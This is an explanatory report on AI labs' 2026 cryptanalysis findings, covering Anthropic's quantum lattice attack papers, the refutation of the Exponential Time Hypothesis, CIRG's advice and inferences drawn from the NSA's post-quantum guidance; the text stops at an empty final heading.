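### The labs' own migration

Anthropic and OpenAI also announced an earlier date for their own migration. They had expected it to be "several years out", but now plan to complete it by the end of June 2027, and sooner for their critical systems. No other signatory had announced a date that early.

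| Company | Target for its own systems | Previous target | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027, critical systems earlier | "Several years out" | December 5 |
| Cloudflare | 2027 | 2029 | December 3 |
| Google | 2029 | Later than 2029 | Earlier in 2026 |

The companies' differing urgency may reflect how much each one knows. The two that made the discoveries are moving fastest, and a firm does not usually rebuild its systems in seven months over a minor finding. If these labs thought an attack was decades away, they could have kept their old schedule.

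But other explanations fit as well. Both labs are young and have far less old equipment to convert than Google, which has phones, browsers and data centers all over the world. They rent much of their computing from cloud companies, which will do part of the work for them. They also hold secrets that a foreign government would want to record now and read in 2032, including details of unreleased models. And they had told everyone else to hurry, so a slow schedule of their own would have been hard to defend. The date is evidence that the labs take the findings seriously, but it is weak evidence of how many years they think remain.

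### How far to trust the labs

Unlike almost everyone else, the two labs know the findings firsthand. They are also competitors, so neither had an obvious reason to share credit with the other unless it was due. But unless they have exchanged results, each lab can vouch only for its own findings.

The companies could both gain and lose from publicizing such findings. Finding a hole in the internet's cryptography shows how good a company's model is, which is valuable advertising, but the company loses if it frightens its customers or persuades officials that its research is too dangerous to continue. The final paragraph of the statement is plainly in part a defense of that research. The labs call such testing "best practice in cryptography" and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar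 discoveries. According to the unnamed sources in the Geo News report, the NSA was then considering limits on this kind of work.

The labs wrote that they had consulted officials about disclosure "while emphasizing the need to move responsibly and quickly", which may mean that they wanted to go faster than the government did. They said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they are withholding the exact timeline along with the methods, so outsiders can't tell whether that meant days or months.

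Some of the companies' claims require less trust than others. Anthropic wrote the lattice papers, so it knows whether the new findings are related to them, and it would gain little from a lie that later publication would expose. The same goes for the claim that NIST's standards are unaffected, since engineers everywhere are about to rely on those standards, as is the NSA for its classified networks. That claim covers only these particular weaknesses and does not guarantee that the standards have no others.

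The denial of an immediate threat is weaker evidence, because the labs had the same reasons as the agencies to play down a practical attack. The best support for it comes from Britain. Constantin reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid and posed no immediate threat. His statement adds the judgment of a second government's technical staff, although they had heard about the discovery from the NSA.

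## Anthropic's published lattice results

On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography in full, with computer-verified proofs, so anyone can check them. Only a small circle can check the undisclosed findings, which the two labs say are unrelated to the papers. In the main paper, Anthropic describes a quantum algorithm for the kind of problem that underlies ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The algorithm is much faster than any earlier method for enormous keys, but far slower for keys of the size people use.

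### Lattices and learning with errors

A lattice is a set of points in a regular pattern. In two dimensions, two arrows drawn from the same starting point define a lattice, which consists of every point you can reach by adding or subtracting whole copies of the arrows. Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography* describes two classic problems, which are to find the lattice point closest to the start and the one closest to a target that lies between the points. Both are easy to solve by eye in two dimensions. The lattices used in cryptography have hundreds of dimensions, and an attacker is given long arrows, so she has to find the rare combinations that almost cancel out. The best known methods for general lattices take time that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even on a quantum computer.

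Learning with errors (LWE) turns this difficulty into a cryptographic key. Naru News gives an example with two secret numbers, a = 2 and b = 3. From the exact equations 2a + 3b = 13 and a + 4b = 14, anyone can work out both numbers. Suppose the owner of the secret instead adds a small random error to each right-hand side and publishes these:

- 2a + 3b = 14
- a + 4b = 13
- 3a + b = 9
- 5a + 2b = 15

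Solving the first two equations now gives a = 3.4 and b = 2.4, which is wrong. An attacker could still find the secret in this example by trying all the small whole numbers. With several hundred unknowns, there are far too many combinations to try, and the usual method of eliminating unknowns one by one accumulates so much error that the result is useless.

The four equations can serve as a public key. A sender adds some of them together, for example the first and third, which gives 5a + 4b = 23. To send a 0, she sends that equation unchanged. To send a 1, she first adds a large number, say 10, to the right-hand side, which gives 5a + 4b = 33. The key's owner knows that 5a + 4b is really 22, and so reads an error of 1 as a 0 and an error of 11 as a 1. An eavesdropper who doesn't know a and b can't tell a small error from a large one. Real schemes keep only remainders after division by a fixed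 number, 3,329 in ML-KEM, so that the size of the right-hand side doesn't reveal the message.

Each whole-number choice of a and b gives a list of four exact right-hand sides, and together these lists form a lattice in four dimensions. The true list, (13, 14, 9, 16), is a point in this lattice, and the published list, (14, 13, 9, 15), is close to it. Recovering the secret means finding the lattice point nearest to the published list.

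### Why the standards use structured lattices

In the plain form of LWE, every coefficient is random. A key with 512 unknowns and 512 equations has 262,144 coefficients, and both sides have to calculate with all of them. ML-KEM reduces this work by deriving most of the coefficients from a few.

A power-of-two cyclotomic ring is a system of polynomial arithmetic in which xⁿ is replaced with −1, where n is the ring's degree. When n is 4, multiplying a polynomial by x shifts its row of four coefficients one place to the right and moves the last coefficient to the front with its sign changed. For example, (3, 1, 4, 2) becomes (−2, 3, 1, 4), and two more shifts give (−4, −2, 3, 1) and (−1, −4, −2, 3). One random row therefore produces a block of n rows, four in this case.

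ML-KEM arranges blocks of degree n = 256 in a k by k square, where k is the rank. The smallest version, ML-KEM-512, has k = 2, and the larger ones have k = 3 and k = 4. ML-KEM-512 therefore needs 1,024 random coefficients instead of 262,144, and computers can multiply by these blocks very quickly. Lattices with this structure are called module lattices, and the matching version of LWE is Module-LWE, or Ring-LWE when there is only one block. ML-KEM-512 has a public key of 800 bytes, while the smallest key in FrodoKEM, a scheme based on unstructured lattices, takes 9,616.

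Cryptographers have long worried that the structure might also help an attacker. An attacker who finds one short arrow in a ring of degree 256 can shift it to get 255 others of the same length, whereas in an unstructured lattice she would learn about only one direction. But Ryan (2026), who works on cryptography at the security firm Trail of Bits, points out in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks ignore the structure and treat the lattice as a generic one.

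### The quantum algorithm

Anthropic has found a way to use the structure, given a large quantum computer. The most precise short account is CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is a panel of 21 cryptographers, several of whom saw the results before publication. The algorithm applies to module lattices built on power-of-two cyclotomic rings. With rank k and degree n, and ignoring minor factors, its running time is

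n^(poly(k) log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k stays fixed, this is n^(O(log n)), which computer scientists call quasi-polynomial.

The simplest function of this type is n^(log₂ n), which equals 2^((log₂ n)²). At n = 256 the exponent of 2 is 8², or 64, and at n = 512 it is 9², or 81. With an exponential attack, doubling n would double the exponent. Cryptographers had expected attacks on structured lattices to be exponential in n, so a designer could count on doubling n to roughly square the attacker's work, but this no longer holds against a quantum attacker.

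The algorithm looks for the part of the lattice where the points are most crowded. An LWE key defines a lattice containing one unusually short vector, made from the secret and the errors. Shifted copies of this vector are just as short, so they generate a sublattice whose points are packed more tightly than the rest. In *人类最强加密防线被破解？*, the Chinese newsletter 每日天使 (2026) describes the main tool as the canonical filtration, which sorts a lattice into layers of decreasing density and resembles a construction from algebraic geometry. The secret lies in the densest layer. A quantum computer takes random samples from a companion lattice called the dual, an ordinary computer uses them to rebuild the layers one at a time, and a fast test confirms the answer. According to 每日天使, nobody had used the filtration to attack lattice cryptography before.

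The algorithm covers some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, with limits on the modulus and the sizes of the secret and errors. Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. Others had already found quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for related problems. One appears in *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem* (Bai, Jangir and colleagues, 2025). Earlier in 2026, an Anthropic researcher working with the company's model Mythos Preview had improved the best key-recovery attack on HAWK, a proposed lattice-based signature scheme. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June.

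### Why ML-KEM and ML-DSA are still safe

An algorithm can be faster than another on all sufficiently large inputs and still be slower at every size anyone will ever use. The table below illustrates this with invented constants, assuming that the new attack takes 2^(16 (log₂ n)²) operations and the best old attack takes 2^(n/2).

| Degree n | New attack (invented) | Old attack (invented) | Cheaper |
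|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^1024 | 2^128 | Old |
| 1,024 | 2^1600 | 2^512 | Old |
| 4,096 | 2^2304 | 2^2048 | Old |
| 8,192 | 2^2704 | 2^4096 | New |
| 65,536 | 2^4096 | 2^32768 | New |

The new attack becomes faster than the old one at about n = 4,800, where both take nearly 2^2400 operations, too many to carry out. Larger keys are still harder to break than smaller ones, but they add less security than their designers thought.

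An attacker would try to reduce the constant. Lowering it from 16 to 2 in this example would make the new attack match the old one at n = 256. Lowering it to 1 would bring the attack down to 2^64 steps, putting the scheme at serious risk once a large quantum computer existed.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA are also protected by the way they scale. According to CIRG, the speedup appears as n grows, but these standards keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising k, which is in the exponent of the new attack's operation count. Raising k strengthens them even more against this attack than against old ones. In the invented example, suppose that the 16 is really 4k² with k = 2, and that the old attack takes 2^(nk/4) operations. Going from k = 2 to k = 4 then raises the old attack's operation count from 2^128 to 2^256, and the new attack's from 2^1024 to 2^4096.

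The real figures are worse for the attacker than the invented ones. CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it needs. It concluded that, even under assumptions that favour the attacker, 2^1000 quantum operations would be "far below" what the attack needs for ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions. The number 2^1000 has 302 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. 每日天使 reports from the main paper that some steps of an attack on ML-KEM-512 would involve lattices with more than 2^10400 dimensions, so nobody could write down even one of their points. The newsletter also cites Cloudflare's estimate that the attack would need at least billions of logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer. Cloudflare says in the summary of *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) that the attack would take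 longer than the life of the galaxy. The title of Anthropic's paper includes the word "galactic", computer scientists' usual joking term for an algorithm that is useful only on impossibly large inputs.

A third lattice standard, the signature scheme FN-DSA, relies on a related problem called NTRU. The argument about rank doesn't apply to it, because FN-DSA reaches its higher security level by raising n from 512 to 1,024. Ryan still groups it with the other two, since both values are far smaller than the attack requires. He thinks all three need their key strengths reassessed. If cryptographers improve the attack's dependence on n but not on k, FN-DSA may be the most exposed of the three.

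### The other three papers

In the other three papers, Anthropic strengthens the case for unstructured lattices. The main technique is the reduction, a proof that anyone who could solve problem B could also solve problem A. If A is an old problem that no one has been able to solve, a reduction is a good reason to trust that B is hard too.

- In one paper, Anthropic shows that an efficient method for LWE would, with the help of a quantum computer, yield an efficient method for finding approximately shortest arrows in any lattice. LWE is therefore at least as hard as that classic problem.
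- In another, it shows that LWE with small errors and a second classic problem, finding a full set of short independent arrows, are equivalent for a quantum computer. If one falls, so does the other.
- In the last, it constructs a public-key encryption scheme whose security follows from the difficulty of estimating the length of the shortest arrow to within a factor of roughly n, where n is now the lattice's dimension. The proof needs no quantum step. The original 2005 proof that LWE is hard did need one, so it assumed that lattice problems are hard for quantum computers as well.

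These results rule out the possibility that LWE is easy while the older lattice problems remain hard. They don't rule out a fast algorithm for the older problems, and because they are also asymptotic, engineers can't use them to choose key lengths. CIRG still regarded them, together with Anthropic's failure to find better attacks, as "meaningful evidence" for the post-quantum security of mainstream unstructured systems. The strength of the evidence from that failure depends on how thoroughly the company's models searched, which is one reason the group asked labs to report unsuccessful attacks.

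### Who found the results, and what the computer checked

Anthropic attributes the results to "an internal research Claude model" and says that AI models also wrote the formal proofs. The four papers total 541 pages, 283 of them on the attack. According to 每日天使, the company formalised 132 main theorems and 190 intermediate statements in Lean 4, a language in which a program checks each step of a proof. The check takes a little over an hour on a 12-core machine, so others can repeat it on a good desktop computer.

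That settles whether the formal theorems are true. Someone must still compare them with the theorems in the papers, because Lean can't check whether a definition of "module lattice" matches the one cryptographers use. Anthropic leaves this comparison to the reader, as 每日天使 notes. Number 10's blog post *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) makes the same objection more sharply, arguing that formal correctness does not establish every published claim. The objection is fair, but a mismatch of this kind is a much smaller worry than an error on page 200 of a proof that no human has had time to read. It also has little bearing on the practical question, since a gap between the papers and the formal theorems would more likely weaken the attack than strengthen it.

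### Classical attacks from the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A few weeks earlier, AI research had produced another theoretical attack on structured lattices, this one for ordinary computers. It grew out of work on 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied. A typical condition is "x₁ is true or x₄ is false or x₇ is true". Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. Faster methods had reduced the exponent to a fraction of n, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was the conjecture that no method could reduce it below some fixed fraction.

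The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, 2026, and published both the manuscript and a Lean proof (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the next day. Its algorithm takes 2^(o(n)) steps, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. The algorithm also counts the solutions instead of only detecting one. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explained the result for programmers the same day, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described a simpler refutation a month later.

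Satisfiability algorithms matter to cryptography because searching for a key is a satisfiability problem. Each bit of the private key becomes a variable, and the test of whether the private key matches the public key becomes a list of conditions. Any method for satisfying the conditions will find the key. But the test needs many extra variables for its intermediate steps. Multiplying two n-bit numbers by the school method, for example, takes about n² steps, and an algorithm that only slightly lowers the exponent in 2^(n²) is much slower than trying all 2^n keys. The attacker therefore needs a test whose size is close to n.

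Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, derives such a test for Ring-LWE. The document is dated November 21, and its byline reads "ChatGPT (with a lot of prompting from Nigel Paul Smart)". The structure of the ring again helps the attacker, because it allows a compact description of the multiplication. The resulting attack takes time

2^(O(mnr / √log(mnr))),

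where n is the degree, m is the number of published ring equations and r is the number of bits that the attacker keeps from each coefficient. When m and r stay small, the exponent is n divided by the square root of a logarithm, which is only just better than exponential. The basic version assumes that the secret consists of zeros and ones, and the time bound depends on a theorem from the ETH research. Smart calls the derivation expository and does not claim a practical attack.

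CIRG mentions "slightly subexponential-time attacks on structured lattices" that use OpenAI's refutation, and states that Anthropic's result is separate from them. It does not name the attacks, but Smart's fits the description.

Researchers have applied the same idea to elliptic curves. *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a Slovak news item by kjfriedo, reports that a group in Bochum, including Akshima and Kiltz, released a preprint in late October with a classical algorithm for the discrete logarithm problem. On November 24, a paper with a deterministic subexponential algorithm appeared in the cryptography preprint archive ePrint. *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, the title of an article about that paper by the Japanese engineer 菅野, asks whether elliptic-curve signatures have really been broken.

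OpenAI's algorithm does not provide a practical way to break 256-bit elliptic-curve keys. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that even the better of its two versions tries every possibility for any problem with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a problem of that size. An attacker who used the algorithm against a 256-bit curve would in effect be trying every private key, while the existing square-root attack needs only 2^128 steps. Szeider's figure is specific to OpenAI's algorithm, and a simpler refutation might have a lower threshold. But the threshold would have to fall by a factor of more than 2^130,000 before anyone needed to change a key.

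### CIRG and its advice

CIRG says its purpose is to review advances in code-breaking and advise on how to disclose them. Its 21 members serve in a personal capacity. They include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins and Nadia Heninger of UC San Diego. Several others helped build lattice cryptography, including Chris Peikert, Daniele Micciancio and Vadim Lyubashevsky. Lyubashevsky helped design the schemes that became ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

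Anthropic shared drafts with several of these cryptographers and with the US government on November 16. The group became public only on the weekend before the papers came out. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) recounts that its appearance led to more speculation, because people had been hearing rumours of a catastrophic break and now learned that 21 well-known cryptographers had formed an incident team.

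Some CIRG members have reputations that depend on lattices, but the group's advice doesn't suggest that this made it too reassuring. CIRG expects others to improve the attack "in the near future", and strongly recommends that NIST give priority to standardising competing systems based on other designs, even less efficient ones.

The group also recommends continuing the migration. A quantum computer far smaller than the new attack requires would break the systems in use now, so waiting for a perfect replacement leaves the weaker protection in place for longer. Organisations that adopt ML-KEM or ML-DSA should choose the highest security level each application can support, which in practice means a larger k. Ryan advises organisations already using them to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while hurriedly replacing keys is more dangerous than the attack.

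CIRG encourages hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. The common hybrid of Curve25519 and ML-KEM fits that description and protects against a classical attack on lattices. It would not help against Anthropic's algorithm, because a quantum computer able to run it could easily break Curve25519 with Shor's algorithm. Protecting against a quantum attack on lattices would require pairing ML-KEM with another post-quantum scheme. The obvious candidate is HQC, which NIST has chosen as a backup and which, as Otto notes, rests on different mathematics.

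### Whether it deserved the publicity

Much of the publicity came before the papers. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who had been briefed, posted a cryptographic hash of the main paper's title. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and posting one lets a person prove later that they knew the text without revealing it now. But anyone can hash a guess and compare the result with the posted hash, and titles of mathematics papers are fairly predictable. Michael DeBono used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to generate plausible titles until one matched.

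Aaronson (2026), a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas, explained the title to the public in *Now It Can Be Told*, a few hours before Anthropic released the paper. He called the result "a huge development in cryptanalysis" and wrote that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography were "not really 'post-quantum' at all". He recalled asking, when NIST chose structured lattices, "why dance on the ledge?" He also wrote that current encryption was in no imminent danger, because the attack needed a quantum computer, its constants were huge, and systems in use combined lattices with older methods.

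Aaronson's main reason for concern was that constants "can be and very often are improved". That is true of many algorithms, but not all. For decades mathematicians have had methods of multiplying matrices that are faster in theory but go unused, because the matrices would have to be too large to exist. After the paper came out, it became clear that the constants were not the only obstacle. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an update in which Aaronson wrote that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can improve that part. Given this update, his first description seems too strong for ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

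Number 10 took the opposite view, accusing Anthropic of "stoking fear" and pointing out that a better asymptotic running time does not make it practical to break codes. The accusation is hard to sustain against Anthropic's own announcement. According to Chowdhary's summary, *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (2026), the company said that the results had no practical consequences for today's security, that the method was dramatically slower than existing ones at real key sizes, and that it had tried and failed to extend the method into a practical threat. It still called ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available. The alarming part was its admission that the results had lowered its "long-term confidence" in structured lattices, but leaving that out would have been misleading given what the papers contain.

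The two weeks of partial secrecy are easier to criticise. Aaronson could not see why Anthropic didn't publish as soon as the rumours started, given that nobody was in immediate danger. Reviewers needed time to check a 283-page attack and estimate how much computation it would take, and CIRG's estimate of 2^1000 calmed people more than anything else. But by the time that estimate appeared, the public had spent days hearing that AI might have broken the internet's encryption.

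## What the NSA's list of algorithms suggests

The labs have not named the affected algorithms, so outsiders have looked for clues in the government's advice. The most detailed advice is in the NSA guidance, the technical document issued with the NSA notice on December 2, where the NSA tells operators which algorithms to search for and which they may keep using for now. Valsorda concluded from it the same day that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Other engineers replied that the NSA had left those curves off its approved list for years.

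### The algorithms to find and the ones to keep

The guidance, which has the title "Immediate Actions to Push Toward Post-Quantum", has six steps and begins with an inventory, according to the R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026). Operators should record which algorithms each system uses for key exchange, signatures and certificates. They should check particularly for algorithms that appear on neither of the NSA's approved lists, CNSA 1.0 and CNSA 2.0. The NSA gives five examples:

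- DSA, an old signature scheme that relies on discrete logarithms in ordinary modular arithmetic, as in the earlier example with 17.
- Elliptic curves other than P-384 and the even larger P-521, whether for key exchange or for ECDSA, the usual elliptic-curve signature scheme.
- EdDSA, a newer elliptic-curve signature scheme. Its most common version, Ed25519, uses Curve25519.
- Deprecated Diffie–Hellman groups, which are mostly moduli that are now too short.
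- Pairing-based cryptography, which uses special elliptic curves for tasks such as merging thousands of signatures into one.

The NSA does not mention P-256 by name, but the second example covers it, along with Bitcoin's secp256k1.

Operators should turn on post-quantum settings wherever they exist. Where they don't, the NSA recommends the "strongest approved classical options", meaning those on CNSA 1.0, according to *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026). For roots, the top-level keys used to certify all the others, the NSA accepts P-384 or RSA with 3,072-bit keys. According to a footnote, some older systems may need 2,048-bit RSA. Operators who need hybrid key exchange may use it if they follow the internet standard RFC 10024.

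The NSA does not say that anyone has broken or weakened the algorithms it lists. Matishak and Martin point out that none of them is currently approved for national security systems.

### Suite B, CNSA 1.0 and CNSA 2.0

The NSA's lists have changed direction twice. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, describes the history in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). In 2005 the NSA urged everyone to move from RSA to elliptic curves, and its list then, Suite B, included P-256. Ten years later it told vendors who hadn't yet moved not to spend much on doing so and to prepare for quantum-resistant algorithms instead. Its next list, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite (CNSA 1.0), left out P-256 and brought back RSA. The NSA (2022) announced the post-quantum successor to CNSA 1.0, CNSA 2.0, in September 2022.

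| List | Introduced | Public-key algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Suite B | 2005 | P-256 and P-384 |
| CNSA 1.0 | 2015 | P-384; RSA and Diffie–Hellman with at least 3,072 bits |
| CNSA 2.0 | 2022 | ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87; LMS or XMSS for signing software |

ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87 are the largest versions of the two lattice standards. LMS and XMSS are signature schemes built from hash functions.

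As Wang notes, CNSA 1.0 oddly requires 192 bits of security from elliptic curves but only 128 from RSA and Diffie–Hellman. P-256 also offers 128 bits, so the NSA would have kept it if it had applied the same 128-bit standard to elliptic curves. Wang suspects that the NSA already knew of a weakness in the smaller curves by 2015. Whatever the reason, the NSA dropped P-256 long before any AI model could do mathematical research.

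National policy deprecated CNSA 1.0 in 2025, according to conference slides by the NSA's Morgan Stern (2026), but it was still in use in December 2026. In earlier slides, Stern (2025) wrote that operators would keep using its algorithms until their products could run CNSA 2.0. CNSA 1.0 was therefore the obvious fallback for any advice the NSA gave that December.

### Valsorda's inference

Valsorda's argument has roughly five steps.

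1. The NSA attributes the new threat to discoveries by AI companies, and mentions it "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing". A better quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat unless someone had also made great progress on building the computer to run it, and the NSA reports no such progress. The attack is therefore classical.
2. The NSA's examples include P-256 by exclusion and Ed25519 under EdDSA. This puts both main families of 256-bit curves under suspicion.
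3. DSA and the old Diffie–Hellman groups have nearly disappeared from web connections, so their presence on the list says little.
4. Pairing-based systems mostly use groups of about 256 bits. The group here is the set of points that multiples of the base point can reach, and its size determines the cost of the square-root attack. The popular pairing curve BLS12-381 has a 381-bit prime, but its group size is a 255-bit number, so the attack takes about as many steps as it does on P-256.
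5. RSA is not among the examples, and the NSA offers both RSA and P-384 as stopgaps. What the important examples have in common is an elliptic-curve group of about 256 bits.

He calls the document a "get off 256-bit elliptic curves" advisory and infers that the NSA has no new concern about lattices. The document's main advice is to adopt post-quantum cryptography. It mentions only in a footnote that national security systems must follow CNSA 2.0, which requires the largest versions of the algorithms. If the NSA had been worried about ML-KEM, it would have had reason to put the larger sizes in the main text.

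Bellovin largely agrees about the curves. He isn't surprised that longer ones survive, because key length has always mattered. He is more surprised that RSA is still acceptable, and takes this to suggest that AI systems have made no progress on factoring. That goes a little too far, because the NSA could still accept RSA-3072 as a stopgap even after a major discovery, such as an attack that reduced its security from 128 bits to 120.

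The first step is fairly sound, although it depends on a single phrase. If a lab had found a version of Shor's algorithm that needed a machine a tenth as large, the NSA would have had good reason to hurry, but it would probably have described the discovery as part of the quantum threat rather than something alongside it. P-384 would also be a poor stopgap against such an algorithm, since moving up from P-256 multiplies the work in Shor's algorithm by only about 3.4. But P-384 was already on the NSA's list, so its presence can't show what kind of attack the NSA had in mind.

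### What the NSA would have written anyway

Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who runs the firm Symbolic Software, raised the main objection on the same day. According to the summary in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), he argued that the NSA dropped P-256 from its list a decade ago, so its absence now is weak evidence of a new break. Kobeissi was not arguing against the migration. In April, Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* (2026) had advised all the firm's clients to design new systems around post-quantum algorithms.

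Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, reached a similar view by looking at the other half of the guidance. Earlier NSA documents already specified P-384 and RSA with at least 3,072 bits, so Hurst would expect those choices "with or without a new attack". Hurst trusts Valsorda's judgment and thinks he may be right about the curves, but doesn't think the public wording is enough to settle the question.

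If no AI company had found anything, the NSA might still have published guidance in December 2026, because of the January 1 deadline for new purchases. Most of the list would have been the same. The NSA would have told operators to look for anything outside its two lists, which had excluded P-256 since 2015 and had never included Ed25519. DSA and short Diffie–Hellman moduli were obsolete. P-384 and RSA-3072 would have been the fallback because they were the approved older options.

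People had asked about the missing curve before, in a thread titled *Why is the NSA deprecating p256 ECDHE?* on the forum of Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority. One participant saw nothing to suggest that anyone had broken elliptic curves, and thought the NSA probably wanted longer keys for systems that would stay in service for many years.

The NSA's examples also include curves that are too large for Valsorda's explanation. One is the curve used by Ed448, a version of EdDSA, which gives about 224 bits of security. Valsorda writes that Ed25519 is the only version of EdDSA in NIST's specifications, but NIST has approved Ed448 too. The examples also cover the Brainpool curves, a German family with sizes up to 512 bits. Against published attacks, both Ed448 and the largest Brainpool curve are stronger than P-384, which the NSA accepts. The examples cover these curves because they are outside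 the NSA's two lists, not because of the size of their groups.

This makes the second and fifth steps much weaker. We can infer almost nothing about the AI findings just from the fact that the NSA flags P-256 and accepts P-384.

### The missing RSA keys

The treatment of RSA is harder to explain this way. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that CNSA 1.0 also excludes RSA with 2,048-bit keys, because it requires 3,072. If the NSA was listing everything unapproved, short RSA keys should have been one of the first examples, because they are extremely common. The list omits them, and the NSA even tolerates them in its footnote on roots.

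| Algorithm | Bits of security on published methods | On CNSA 1.0 | Treatment in the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | About 112 | No | Tolerated where older systems need it |
| RSA-3072 | About 128 | Yes | Accepted as a stopgap |
| P-256 | About 128 | No | Operators should look for it |
| P-384 | About 192 | Yes | Accepted as a stopgap |
| Ed448 | About 224 | No | Operators should look for it |

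With published methods, attacking P-256 takes about 65,000 (2^16) times as much work as attacking RSA-2048. The NSA nevertheless makes an exception for RSA-2048 but not for P-256.

Garrett offers two explanations. The innocent one is that some old software supports nothing stronger than RSA-2048, while nearly everything that supports P-256 also supports P-384. Operators using P-256 can switch to P-384, so the NSA has no reason to make an exception for P-256. The worrying explanation is that P-256 has become weaker than RSA-2048.

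Garrett mentions some hardware that complicates the innocent explanation. Many computers contain a security chip called a TPM, which stores private keys so that software can't copy them, and most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256. Their owners can't move up to P-384, but they can switch to RSA-2048 if they accept slower signatures, so an exception for RSA alone would be enough for them. The footnote is also about roots, and old devices usually have RSA roots built in. An official who knew nothing of the AI findings could have written it for that reason.

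RSA's absence from the inventory list is harder to explain, because an agency would want operators to inventory their short RSA keys. The NSA introduced the list with "e.g.", so it may be incomplete. But every example on it depends on discrete logarithms rather than factoring, which would be a coincidence if the NSA had been thinking only about which algorithms it had approved. This pattern is the best evidence in the list itself that something has changed in the security of discrete logarithms.

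However, the list does not point specifically to 256-bit curves. DSA and Diffie–Hellman rely on discrete logarithms in modular arithmetic, so the list could equally reflect a general advance that affects both modular arithmetic and elliptic curves. The NSA still directs operators to CNSA 1.0, which includes 3,072-bit Diffie–Hellman, and this is some evidence against a general advance.

### Pairings and hybrids

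Kobeissi's objection doesn't apply to pairings in the same way, because the NSA never removed them from a list. But it is unclear why anyone at the NSA thought of them. Pairings are common in cryptocurrencies but rare in the equipment that national security operators run, although some push-to-talk phones used by emergency services rely on a pairing scheme designed by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Valsorda takes the mention of pairings as a hint that someone had been thinking about 256-bit groups in general.

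Pairings had a known problem before any of this, though. A pairing is a function e that takes two points on suitable curves and returns a number in a finite field, a system of arithmetic related to the remainders used earlier. It has the property that

e(aG, H) = e(G, H)^a.

An attacker who wants the private key a behind the public key A = aG can therefore compute e(A, H) and e(G, H), then look for the exponent that turns the second into the first. This turns an elliptic-curve problem into a discrete logarithm problem in a finite field, where mathematicians do have shortcuts. Designers of pairing curves make the field large enough to compensate, but in 2016 researchers improved the shortcuts, and some popular pairing curves fell from 128 bits of security to about 100. A cautious official could have put pairings on the list for that reason alone, so their inclusion is only mildly surprising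 and is weaker evidence than Valsorda suggests.

The permission to use hybrids is a clearer change. According to Wang, the NSA and GCHQ had resisted hybrids, calling them complicated and inefficient, and had said they would buy products that used only post-quantum algorithms. In October 2025, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, who designed Curve25519, alleged that the two agencies were pressing standards bodies to endorse dropping the elliptic-curve half, according to Slashdot's *Cryptologist DJB Alleges NSA is Pushing an End to Backup Algorithms*. Some people suspected that the agencies secretly knew how to break lattice-based cryptography and wanted the backup removed.

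Valsorda attributes the reversal to haste. X25519MLKEM768, which combines Curve25519 with ML-KEM, is by far the most widely available post-quantum key exchange, and an agency that wants everyone to migrate within months can't reasonably reject it. He adds that the change makes the NSA's earlier position look more like a preference for simplicity than a plot.

The reversal may be smaller than it looks. Before December, the NSA had already conceded that some operators might have to adopt hybrids because of a shortage of products or the need for compatibility. The sentence Valsorda quotes also doesn't specify a pairing. One of the standard hybrids for TLS combines P-384 with ML-KEM-1024, both of which the NSA had already approved, so the agency may have meant only that hybrid.

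Anthropic's lattice papers are another possible reason. The government had seen drafts two weeks earlier, and a hybrid is a natural precaution against future classical attacks for anyone who has become slightly less sure of lattices. But haste is the simpler explanation, because the NSA shows no loss of confidence in lattices elsewhere in the guidance.

Even if Valsorda is right about the haste, the permission doesn't show which curves are weak. If Curve25519 were completely broken, X25519MLKEM768 would still be as secure as ML-KEM alone, so the NSA could permit it whether or not the findings affected Curve25519.

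### The urgency

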